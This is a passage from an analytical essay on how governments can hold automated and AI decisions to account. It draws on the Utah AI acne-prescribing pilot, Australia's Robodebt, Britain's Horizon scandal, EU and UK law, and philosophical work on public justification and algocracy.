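But the physician is measuring agreement, and he sees the program's recommendation before forming a view. Several treatments may be reasonable for the same face, so he might approve a cream he would never have chosen. The company could learn more, with little extra work, by having him write his own prescription for each of the 100 patients before he sees the program's. It could also ask a second physician to do the same, since 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians agree.

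These reviews use the physician as the reference, so they can't show that the program is better than he is or support an argument that physicians should defer to it. But the patient probably knows much less about acne than the physician or the program, so a program that is nearly as good as a physician would have epistemic authority over her. She should still override it if, for example, she once reacted badly to an ingredient and the program's questions didn't cover that. To justify no longer requiring the physician's approval, the state only has to show that patients will be about as well off without it, not that the program is better than he is.

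The pilot has an advantage over most public uses of AI because its weekly check-ins could show within months whether patients' acne cleared up. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that the company's monthly reports include the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. These outcomes will be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Acne often improves by itself, and unhappy patients may cancel their subscriptions and disappear from the data. If the company gave half of its patients, chosen at random, a physician's prescription instead, the state could compare the two groups.

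Rare harms are also likely to go undetected in the early stages. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction that a physician would have prevented, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no such case among the first 600 patients. By the time one was likely to appear, physicians would be reviewing only a sample of prescriptions, and only after patients had received them.

The weekly samples in the third stage could be very informative if they are random, but they may be slow to reveal a change. Suppose the physician reviews 20 prescriptions a week, and an update to the program doubles the share he would reject from 4% to 8%. He would need about 230 reviews, nearly three months' worth, to be reasonably sure that anything had changed. In an earlier Utah pilot, in which a program from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class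 of drug and then a random 10% or so, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A 10% sample grows with the number of patients, so a popular program gets a more thorough check.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in pilots of this type human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Patients outside the sample do lose a safeguard, although physicians who reviewed every prescription would also miss some errors. The programme would have a more basic weakness if it moved from one stage to the next just because enough patients had signed up. The stages properly test the system only if the state decides in advance how many rejected prescriptions would stop the programme.

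Goldman's other kinds of evidence are of little help to a patient in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its agreement that it was not endorsing the company's use of AI. The law professor Sara Gerke asked, in comments to ASCO AI in Oncology, whether the program is a medical device that needed review by the Food and Drug Administration. Members of the state's medical licensing board helped develop the acne pilot, but in April 2026 the board had urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports. The figures for clinical agreement come from the company, which has an obvious interest in them.

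Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that he hopes to offer the service to patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in using AI to treat urinary tract infections and influenza. A year of good results with acne would be some evidence that the program can treat teenagers with acne, whose skin problems are much like those of young adults, but almost no evidence about urinary tract infections, which it can't diagnose from a photograph of a face. Nolla would have to build a new record for those infections. It could check the program's diagnoses against bacteria grown in a laboratory from urine samples, which are a better reference than a physician's opinion.

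## Who must answer when an error cannot be shown

A patient in Utah who sued Nolla for harm would have to show that the program's prescription was wrong. She probably couldn't do so if the program had prescribed one of three reasonable creams and her skin got worse anyway.

Many public decisions are even harder to prove wrong. Suppose a council uses a program to predict which applicants for a flat will fall behind on the rent. The program gives one man a risk score of 72 out of 100, and the council lets the flat to someone else. The man insists that he would have paid. Nobody will ever find out, because the council only sees whether applicants pay if it gives them a flat, a problem known as selective labels. It is unclear what the council has to answer for.

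### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone is still a forum if a critical report might lead parliament to act.

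This definition excludes some things that governments often call accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular body has to examine it. Consulting people before a decision doesn't count either, because the definition covers only accounts of what an actor has already done.

In the council's case, the housing officer can tell a tribunal what the man's score was, and the tribunal can ask why she relied on it, but it will have difficulty reaching a judgment. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". The tribunal cannot establish whether the man would have paid, so it cannot find that the prediction was wrong or penalise anyone for it.

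The tribunal can still judge the council's conduct, which is what Bovens's definition covers. Conduct usually leaves evidence even when the outcome does not. The tribunal can find out whether the officer read the man's letter about his new job, and whether anyone tested the program before the council bought it.

It may also have to decide whose conduct to examine. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a recruiter whose managers push her to use a program that rates job applicants. Nobody has trained her properly, so she doesn't know that the program is unsuitable for some of the posts she fills. She can explain her decision honestly, but no reasonable person should be satisfied with the explanation. Punishing her would leave out the managers, and also the software company if it built the program to serve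 its own goals. Loi and Spielkamp argue that if the public can question only the official, the official's answers are a formality.

### Robodebt and the burden of proof

When the evidence doesn't settle a dispute, the burden of proof determines who loses. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. Suppose an agency thinks there is a probability *p* that a woman owes it money. If wrongly taking money from her does harm *W*, and failing to collect a real debt does harm *M*, demanding payment does less harm on average only if

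*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the agency needs a probability above 50%, which is the usual standard in civil courts. If wrongly taking the money is twice as bad, it needs 67%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a criminal court needs 91%.

The Australian government scheme Robodebt demanded money on much weaker evidence. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Computers compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual earnings in tax records. If the annual figure was higher, the government asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply or could not produce payslips, the government often divided the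 annual earnings evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly earnings.

Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A woman is out of work for the first half of the tax year and correctly reports no earnings. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

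| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$600 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$200 | Not claimed |
| Apparent overpayment | A$400 | A$0 |

The apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200 over 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, but with the 10% recovery fee that the department often added, her bill would come to A$5,720.

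Averaging works if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, points out that steady earnings were especially unlikely among students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he spotted the problem in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that". Averaging can also hide a real debt. Under the same rules, someone who failed to report A$400 every second fortnight would owe A$1,300 but appear to owe nothing, because the average would be A$200.

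Ground truth existed in nearly all these cases, in payslips, bank statements and employers' records. Before the scheme, staff had often contacted employers. Robodebt left this work to the people who received the letters, some of whom had to account for earnings as far back as 2010–11. The department could legally demand records, so it could have obtained them far more easily than, say, a former waiter whose restaurant had closed. Many people paid because they couldn't prove that they owed nothing, or because they assumed the government had checked.

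The department treated a claimant's silence or missing payslip as proof of a debt. It could reasonably have asked claimants for information without doing so, since they know most about their own earnings. Suppose it writes to 1,000 people, 400 of whom owe nothing, and a quarter of those 400 can't find their payslips. It will then take money from 100 people who owe nothing. If the department had to prove each debt, the loss would come out of public funds instead when nobody could find the records.

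People who appealed often won. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, did so as early as March 2017. The department did not appeal these rulings or apply them to anyone else. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme also survived several inquiries by oversight agencies. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt calculated from averaged income was not valid.

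The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not comply with the law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's July 2023 report, which called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. According to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Commission also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, so a body whose job was to hold the department to account had failed as well.

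The government had already agreed to refund about A$750 million and cancel the remaining debts. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a massive failure of public administration, but doubted that the claimants could prove that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered much more about what officials had known. The claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The facts about the debts had hardly changed since 2021, so the further payment was mostly due to better evidence about officials' conduct.

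Individuals have faced fewer consequences. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but could not punish those who had left. Bill Browne writes in *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (The Point, 2026) that people chose Robodebt, and that automated data-matching made it possible. That seems right, because the program did the arithmetic it was given, and any official who worked through an example like the one above could have seen the flaw in it.

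### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, the Post Office used evidence from its own accounting software to accuse sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, of theft. Faults in the software, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, created shortfalls in the accounts when no money was missing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. In May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions.

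English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it wasted time. According to the Expert Witness Institute, if someone can show that the software may have been faulty, the burden now shifts back to whoever relies on the evidence.

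It was very hard for a sub-postmaster to show that Horizon had made an error. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but sub-postmasters didn't see it until a large group of them sued the Post Office years later. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her expert had only limited access to Horizon's data. The jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office sued for a shortfall of about £26,000, represented himself and lost. The judge also ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

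The presumption may still have mattered less than people often suppose. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted it in a case against a sub-postmaster. In Castleton's case, the judge put the burden on him because he had signed the branch accounts. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021 mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. The old rule might not have prevented Misra's conviction either. Courts had let people who merely used a system testify that it was working, and a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution at her trial. The error log would probably have helped her more than any rule about the burden of proof.

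A computer's being right most of the time is weak evidence that a disputed entry is correct. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, that thieves cause a large shortfall in 20 of them in a year, and that software faults create a false one in 30 others. The software is then right about 99.7% of branches. But prosecutors look only at the 50 branches with shortfalls, and in 30 of those, or 60%, nobody has stolen anything, so telling a jury only that the system is reliable will badly mislead it.

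The presumption that a computer was working properly also fits machine learning poorly. A program that estimates ages may be working as its designers intended when it classes a 16-year-old as 19, because all such programs make some errors. A court needs to know how often the program is wrong about people like that 16-year-old, and the presumption does not establish that rate.

### The attempt to change the rule

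Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, called the presumption "increasingly unfit". Members of the House of Lords had already tried to remove it in civil and criminal cases through Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

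They tried again in March 2026 with an amendment reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, said the minister had sent him examples of stricter rules abroad. France requires digital evidence to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires some systems to pass formal tests, and India requires evidence to be authenticated. He argued that criminal justice still functioned in these countries. This is good evidence that stricter rules can work, but only some of them would have exposed Horizon's errors, because a printout can be authentic and unaltered and still contain a false total.

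Lady Kidron, an independent peer, asked in the same debate how someone could contest a glitch "without having proper access to the system", according to Parallel Parliament. The amendment left the details to rules of court. Its sponsor withdrew it because the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which are written by a committee of judges and lawyers.

That committee has been cautious. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. The worry is fair, because phone messages and till receipts appear in a great many trials, but it doesn't apply to a rule that takes effect only when someone challenges the evidence. The committee approved narrower changes for ministers to discuss with the peers, which its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026)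 describes as encouraging compliance with conditions already in law. One of these conditions requires the prosecution to prove that information a person typed into a computer was accurate if the output depends on it, but that would not catch a fault in the software.

The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), omitted even these changes. Most of the rules took effect on 5 October, but the part on hearsay, where the changes belong, stayed as it was, and the presumption did not change. American reformers have slowed down too. They had proposed a Rule 707, under which some machine-generated evidence would have to meet the same standard as an expert witness. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the proposal and put it aside for more study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee*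 (2026).

The Post Office is opposing an appeal by the family of a woman convicted on evidence from Capture, the program that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that she had died and that her elderly husband now faced another fight.

### Judging how the decision was made

A waitress with old payslips can prove that her debt is false, and an engineer with the error log can find a fault in Horizon. The man who was refused a flat has no such evidence, because he never had the chance to pay the rent. One response is to hold the council to account for its procedure. It would have to give him the main reasons for his score, test the program before using it, record the version and data it used, and let a different official reconsider the decision. A tribunal can check whether the council did each of these things without knowing whether he would have paid.

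The law already judges professionals by how they did their work. A surgeon whose patient dies is not negligent if she operated as a competent surgeon would have. If she did not, she may be negligent even if nobody can say whether better surgery would have saved the patient, although the family may then win no damages. The Court of Appeal applied a similar idea to software in 2020, when Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared faces in public with a list of wanted people. Nobody had shown that the software was biased, but the court found that the police had broken their equality duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty.

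Computer scientists have also found ways to prove that an agency followed its procedure. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, suggests that an agency publish a cryptographic commitment to its program before making any decisions, so that others would notice if it changed the program afterwards. The agency can later prove mathematically that a score came from the committed program, without revealing how the program works. The man would then know that the council had not made up a special rule for him, though the rule it used could still be a bad one.

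When suppliers or privacy rules keep details of a system from the public, Loi and Spielkamp propose that auditors inspect it on the public's behalf. Some of the 16 sets of guidelines on AI in government that they studied describe something like auditing, but these are often unclear about what auditors are entitled to see and what they are meant to achieve.

Relying on procedure is a problem because an agency can follow one without learning anything. Robodebt had letters, an online form and a right of appeal. According to Browne, a planning office in Tasmania called a hotel developer's job forecasts "reasonable" after consulting Microsoft's Copilot, although the state's Treasury had questioned them. Formally, this counted as a check. Appeals have a similar weakness, since an official who reconsiders the man's case knows no more than the first one about whether he would have paid. If she reverses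 one refusal in ten, that shows how often two officials disagree, but not which of them was right.

Procedure is therefore best at exposing neglect, such as an unread letter or a test nobody ran. It is much less effective at exposing a bad method used by a careful agency. Testing is the most valuable part of procedure, but it requires ground truth, which the council can obtain only for tenants it has accepted.

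### Refusing to make such predictions

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that good procedure cannot fix many of these programs. They study systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then make decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important uses, such as predicting crime, child abuse and failure at school, and found that the same seven criticisms applied to each.

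Several of these problems are technical, and some are familiar from COMPAS and Smart Check, such as relying on a proxy, training on unrepresentative cases and making more errors about some groups than others. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. Much of what happens to people is hard to predict by any method because it depends on future events that no information available today would reveal, such as the man's employer going bankrupt in March.

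Two further criticisms would apply even to a very accurate program. The first is that the council must still decide how to act on a good prediction. If the man is likely to miss his rent, the council could refuse him the flat or help him claim a benefit that covers the rent, and his score doesn't show which would work better. The second is that agencies buy these programs to save time, but giving each person a real chance to contest a prediction uses up much of the time saved, so an agency that promises both savings and careful appeals will probably fail to deliver one of them.

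There is also a moral argument that does not depend on accuracy. A landlord who turns a man away for missing his rent last year is responding to something the man did. The program turns him away because other people with similar files missed theirs. He can't refute this by showing that he has behaved well, and if the council refuses him, he never gets the chance to refute it by paying.

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation fails by its own standards, and that developers should have to show that a use is not harmful before anyone deploys it. A developer could in principle show this. In the council's case, the requirement would shift the burden of proof from the applicant to the council, which seems fair, because the council chose the program and can run tests that the applicant can't.

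One objection is that officials make predictions too. If the council scraps its program, a housing officer may turn the man down because he seems unreliable, just as Amsterdam's caseworkers went on screening claims after the city gave up Smart Check. This objection is strong when the only alternative is an official's hunch, but weaker when the council can avoid predicting at all. It could give the flat to whoever has waited longest, or draw lots among those who qualify, and anyone could check afterwards that it had followed the rule. A bail judge cannot avoid predicting, because the law requires her to consider what the defendant might do if released.

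The argument also covers fewer systems than its title might suggest, because it applies only to those that predict what people will do. It leaves out Robodebt, which calculated past debts, Horizon, which recorded transactions, and a program that estimates a boy's age, which is a present fact. These systems can do as much harm as predictive ones.

### Questioning the program

Jon Kleinberg, who led the bail study, is more hopeful in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), written with Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein. They argue that an algorithm can make decisions easier to examine. A housing officer may not know why she distrusted an applicant, and may not admit it if she does. She can only guess what she would have done if the applicant had been younger, whereas an investigator can rerun a program on the same file with only the age changed.

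Suppose the man's lawyer asks the council to rerun his file with only the address changed, and his score falls from 72 to 41. Nobody has learned whether he would have paid, but the council now has to defend its use of his address. An auditor could run the same test on 1,000 old files without any ground truth. If changing the address reverses 60 of the decisions, she knows how much the address matters to applicants in general.

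Discrimination is harder to find if the program doesn't use the characteristic in question. Smart Check left out nationality, so changing it would not have altered anyone's score, though other facts in the files were presumably related to it. Amsterdam could find the bias only by having investigators judge which flags were wrong, which requires an answer reached independently of the program. Rerunning a program with a changed input is better at showing what influenced an output than whether the output was right.

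Kleinberg and colleagues make their claim conditional on regulation that requires someone to keep the training data, the exact version of the program and a statement of what it was designed to predict, and to let outsiders use them. Because Horizon was software, experts could in principle have examined it more thoroughly than they could a human bookkeeper. This didn't help the sub-postmasters, because Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled the records. Language models are harder to check because they can give different answers to the same question and suppliers withdraw old versions, so an agency may be unable to repeat last year's query on the same version.

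Browne takes almost the opposite view, writing that people have a track record they can be held to, while AI is "a black box". Both descriptions can be accurate. A program is harder to question than an official who has to appear before a tribunal if nobody outside the supplier may test it, but easier if an auditor can run it 1,000 times. The council decides which kind it gets when it signs the contract, and it could refuse to buy a program that auditors may not rerun.

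### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, generally forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based only on automated processing, unless the person consents, a contract requires them or a law permits them. Someone affected by a permitted decision can usually ask for a person to intervene, put their case and contest the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. It suggested that saying how different data would have changed the result may be enough, which is close to the rerun that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend.

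The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, even if a person made the decision. High-risk uses include many decisions about benefits, policing and asylum. This right and the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind. The right depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before then.

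Britain relaxed its rules in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban on automating significant decisions with permission to automate most of them, subject to safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards require an organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. They apply only where no person was meaningfully involved, so a department can avoid them by having an official take the final decision, provided the official does more than approve the output. The Home Office says its officials make the decisions when they use the asylum tools and facial age estimation.

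| Duty | Where it applies | Whether a public body can meet it without ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people about an automated decision | EU and UK | Yes |
| Explain the system's part in the decision | EU | Yes, since an accurate explanation can describe a wrong output |
| Let a person intervene | EU and UK | Yes, though nobody will know whether the person catches errors |
| Let people contest the decision | EU and UK | In form, but they may have no evidence to offer |
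| Keep logs of how the system ran | EU, high-risk systems from December 2027 | Yes |
| Measure and declare accuracy | EU, high-risk systems from December 2027 | No, except against a proxy or people's opinions |

An agency can therefore meet almost all of these duties without finding out how often its system is wrong. The exception is the duty to measure accuracy, which falls mainly on the system's supplier, and the supplier can choose a measure that makes the system look good. If the council's supplier reported how well its program predicts missed rent among existing tenants, the figure might be correct, but the rejected man might still learn very little from it.

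The right to contest a decision is most useful to someone who holds the missing evidence, as many victims of Robodebt did. For someone who can't obtain such evidence, the result depends on how the law requires the tribunal to decide when it remains in doubt. A right of appeal would help the man far more if the council had to show that its program was reliable for applicants like him, and lost if it couldn't.

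### Public registers

To appeal, people also need to know that a program was involved. Britain and the Netherlands publish registers of the algorithms their governments use, and some entries, such as those for Consult and Smart Check, are informative. A register gives a court, a journalist or an auditor a starting point for an investigation, but it is not accountability by Bovens's definition, because nobody has to read it or act on it.

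The British government made its register mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the requirement was introduced, although departments began to publish more entries soon after the report. The register covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly, so it omits many others.

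In November 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government does not centrally track which AI models departments use. Individual departments may keep good records, and a court hearing one person's case could order a department to produce them. But if researchers discovered that a widely used language model tends to leave arrests out of its summaries, officials would have to ask each department whether it uses the model before they could trace the decisions affected by the fault.

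## Whether citizens can be governed by judgements they cannot check

A department that kept perfect records could tell an asylum seeker which AI model had summarised her interview. She might still object that nobody had given her reasons for the decision that she could weigh herself. Many philosophers think a government owes such reasons to everyone it forces to obey. On this view, a decision can be lawful, accurate and well documented and still lack legitimacy, meaning the government has no right to impose it.

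### Public justification

Public justification is the requirement that binding decisions rest on reasons that those bound by them can assess and accept. John Rawls, its most influential defender, pointed out in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that political power is always coercive, because the state punishes people who disobey. He also thought that people who reason freely will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, however careful they are. If the state justifies a law with a belief that only some citizens hold, it subjects the rest to other people's beliefs. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, treat the duty as mutual. People who want to impose their will on you must give you reasons you can understand, and you owe them the same.

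A judgement can be correct and still not meet this requirement. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund: even if the Pope had a direct line to God, it would not follow that the state could force atheists to obey Catholic doctrine.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a law is publicly justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Philosophers disagree about whether this must be the same reason for everyone. Suppose a Christian supports a law closing shops on Sundays because the day is holy, and a shop worker supports it because she wants a day off. Some philosophers would accept the law on those grounds, while others would demand a reason that both could share. On a common middle position, any reason counts if it is good by standards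 everyone shares, which allows appeals to census figures but not to revelation.

No law has everyone's actual agreement, so philosophers usually ask what people would have reason to accept if they were better informed and reasoned better. How much better we imagine them to be matters a great deal when the judgement comes from a machine. An imaginary citizen who could follow any calculation might accept an output that no living person understands. But if that were enough, a government could claim public justification for any output, and nobody could show that the claim was wrong. The standard is useful only if it refers to people roughly as they are, with help they could really get.

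The argument against governing by unverifiable outputs is that binding decisions need reasons that citizens can assess. An output that nobody outside the system can verify is not such a reason, so decisions that rest on it lack legitimacy.

### The threat of algocracy

Binns applies the idea of public justification to a bank whose program refuses a customer a loan. The bank might defend the refusal by citing the program's past successes, the science behind its tests or even divine providence, and the customer might reject all of these. The bank's explanations become an empty formality if its own standards prevail, but if the customer's prevail, anyone can veto even the most accurate system. Binns therefore proposes that both sides appeal to principles that all reasonable people share. This restricts customers as well as companies. For example, a tenant who loses an advantage that landlords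 used to give members of his religion has no complaint that others need to accept.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is more pessimistic. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. This can happen without machines taking control, and officials may still sign every decision. Danaher separates the worry that governments collect data in secret from the worry that nobody can follow how their systems reach decisions, and he thinks the second has received too little attention.

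Danaher's example is a type of Amazon warehouse where software puts each product wherever there is shelf space. This wastes less space than sorting by type, but unrelated goods sit side by side, so workers can't find anything without the software, even though they know what it is for. Danaher fears that governments could end up in the same position by adopting one useful program after another. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

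Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so a program that catches tax evaders or avoids an official's prejudice has something in its favour. He doesn't conclude that governments should ban the programs, but he doubts the usual remedies. A human reviewer is little help if nobody can follow the program, and if only specialists can follow it, citizens are governed by those specialists instead.

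Opacity may matter less than Danaher supposes if people know what a system is meant to do. Binns suggests that users of a search engine may care less about how it ranks pages than about whether it favours popular or authentic ones. But Binns thinks we may reject an official's justification if it is only that a neural network produced the answer. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects that opacity is not illegitimate in itself but becomes so when it leads to breaches of duties that rulers owe the public. It adds that algorithms don't seem to have such duties. This account of opacity seems right, but the algorithms' lack of duties doesn't excuse governments, because the officials who adopt an algorithm still have duties of their own.

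### An oracle recommends a tax reform

Suppose a government owns an oracle, a machine that has answered 10,000 questions whose answers people could check, all correctly. By the rule of three, its error rate on questions like these is probably below 0.03%. The oracle now recommends, without giving reasons, that the government replace a sales tax with a land tax. A widow with a small pension and a large garden would pay £800 more a year.

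The minister can point her to the oracle's record, which is a better public reason than the short argument implies. People can check that a source has been right 10,000 times without sharing a religion or following a calculation, so its record can sometimes substitute for reasoning that nobody understands. Danaher would reply that citizens must also be able to examine the factors behind a system's success. That seems too strict for questions of fact, since it would also rule out DNA tests that jurors can't analyse.

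Nobody has ever checked an answer to the question of whether a country should tax land, and a recommendation on it depends on several kinds of claim.

| Claim | Kind | How far the oracle's record supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The widow's land is worth £400,000 | Fact | Strongly, if the 10,000 questions included valuations |
| The new tax will raise as much as the old one within three years | Forecast | Partly, depending on its record with similar forecasts |
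| A tax on inheritance would have raised less | Forecast about an option not taken | Weakly, because such claims are seldom checkable |
| Cheaper goods for poor families matter more than the widow's £800 | Value | Not at all |

Parliament could fix much of this by choosing the aims itself. Suppose it decides that a reform must raise the same revenue, leave nobody in the poorest fifth worse off and eliminate as few jobs as possible, and asks the oracle which of six reforms would do this best. The answer is then a forecast. The widow still can't follow the reasoning behind it, but she can attack the aims, vote against the party that chose them, and see in three years whether the poorest fifth are worse off.

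Suppose the oracle does give reasons, but in a million lines that only another machine can follow. If the lines form a proof that a small, well-tested program can check, as with proofs in Lean, everyone gains assurance that no step is wrong. If the second machine is just another oracle, its agreement adds confidence only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Either way, the widow has more evidence that the reasoning is sound but doesn't understand it any better.

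The widow would gain more from seeing the argument's premises than its steps. Its million lines might start from the claims that people over 70 rarely move house and that a pound is worth more to a poor family than to a comfortable one. If officials had to publish these premises in plain words, an estate agent could dispute the first and the widow could dispute the second, even if neither could follow the rest of the argument. Software can list every assumption in a formal proof, but some assumptions in an ordinary argument would probably stay hidden.

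The widow could also ask her own AI assistant to explain the million lines. Danaher doubts that this would restore her control, and cites chess teams that pair a person with a computer. The strongest players were not always the best partners, because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine. An assistant that served her interests would still be worth having, as a good accountant is, but she would be deferring to it instead of to the oracle.

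### The experts citizens already rely on

Citizens already live under judgements they can't check. Few people could assess a central bank's model of inflation or the safety data for a vaccine. If a decision were legitimate only when the people bound by it could follow all the reasoning, most of modern government would be illegitimate even without AI.

Thomas Christiano's chapter in *Deliberative Systems* (2012) offers a way to accept this dependence without giving up political equality. Citizens choose society's basic aims, and the trade-offs between them, by voting for parties that offer different packages. Politicians, officials and experts then find the means. Christiano thinks this division suits what each group knows. People learn about their own interests and values by living, whereas working out how a minimum wage affects employment is a full-time job. Citizens also have more at stake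 in the choice of aims than in a theory of employment, which is less likely to favour one part of society over another. They stay "in the driver's seat" as long as the experts pursue the aims that citizens chose.

That condition is hard to meet because citizens can't watch the experts closely. Christiano relies on four supports. Solidarity lets people trust experts who share their aims, such as economists who work for their party or union. Overlapping understanding links experts to everyone else through people who know part of each other's fields. For example, a policy analyst can follow much of what an economist says and explain it to a legislator. Competition gives the other party's experts a motive to find mistakes. Finally, incompetent or dishonest experts face sanctions, such as losing their reputation or job. A free press helps by telling the public what rival experts have found.

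Some of these supports already exist for AI systems. Journalists found the flaws in COMPAS, and Amsterdam let them examine Smart Check. An opposition party can use its own model to argue against the government's tax reform. A supplier can lose a contract over an error, and a minister can lose an election. But these sanctions work only if somebody notices the error, and journalists can't test a system without access to it.

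Overlapping understanding is harder to replace. Economists can still check much of what today's models write about tax, so they can explain it to politicians as they would a colleague's work. They would be unable to check the oracle's work, so they could not explain it in the same way. A second machine might produce a simple version for the minister, but no person could tell whether it was faithful to the original.

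Several models could supply competition if their mistakes were independent. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions about tax and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in 1,000, and a unanimous answer will be wrong about once in 730 cases. Now suppose that all three get the same 5% of questions wrong because they were trained on the same mistaken textbooks, and that their other mistakes are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but a unanimous answer is now wrong about once in 17 cases. A minister who saw only that the models agreed could not tell which situation she was in. To find out, she would need to test them on questions with known answers, which requires ground truth.

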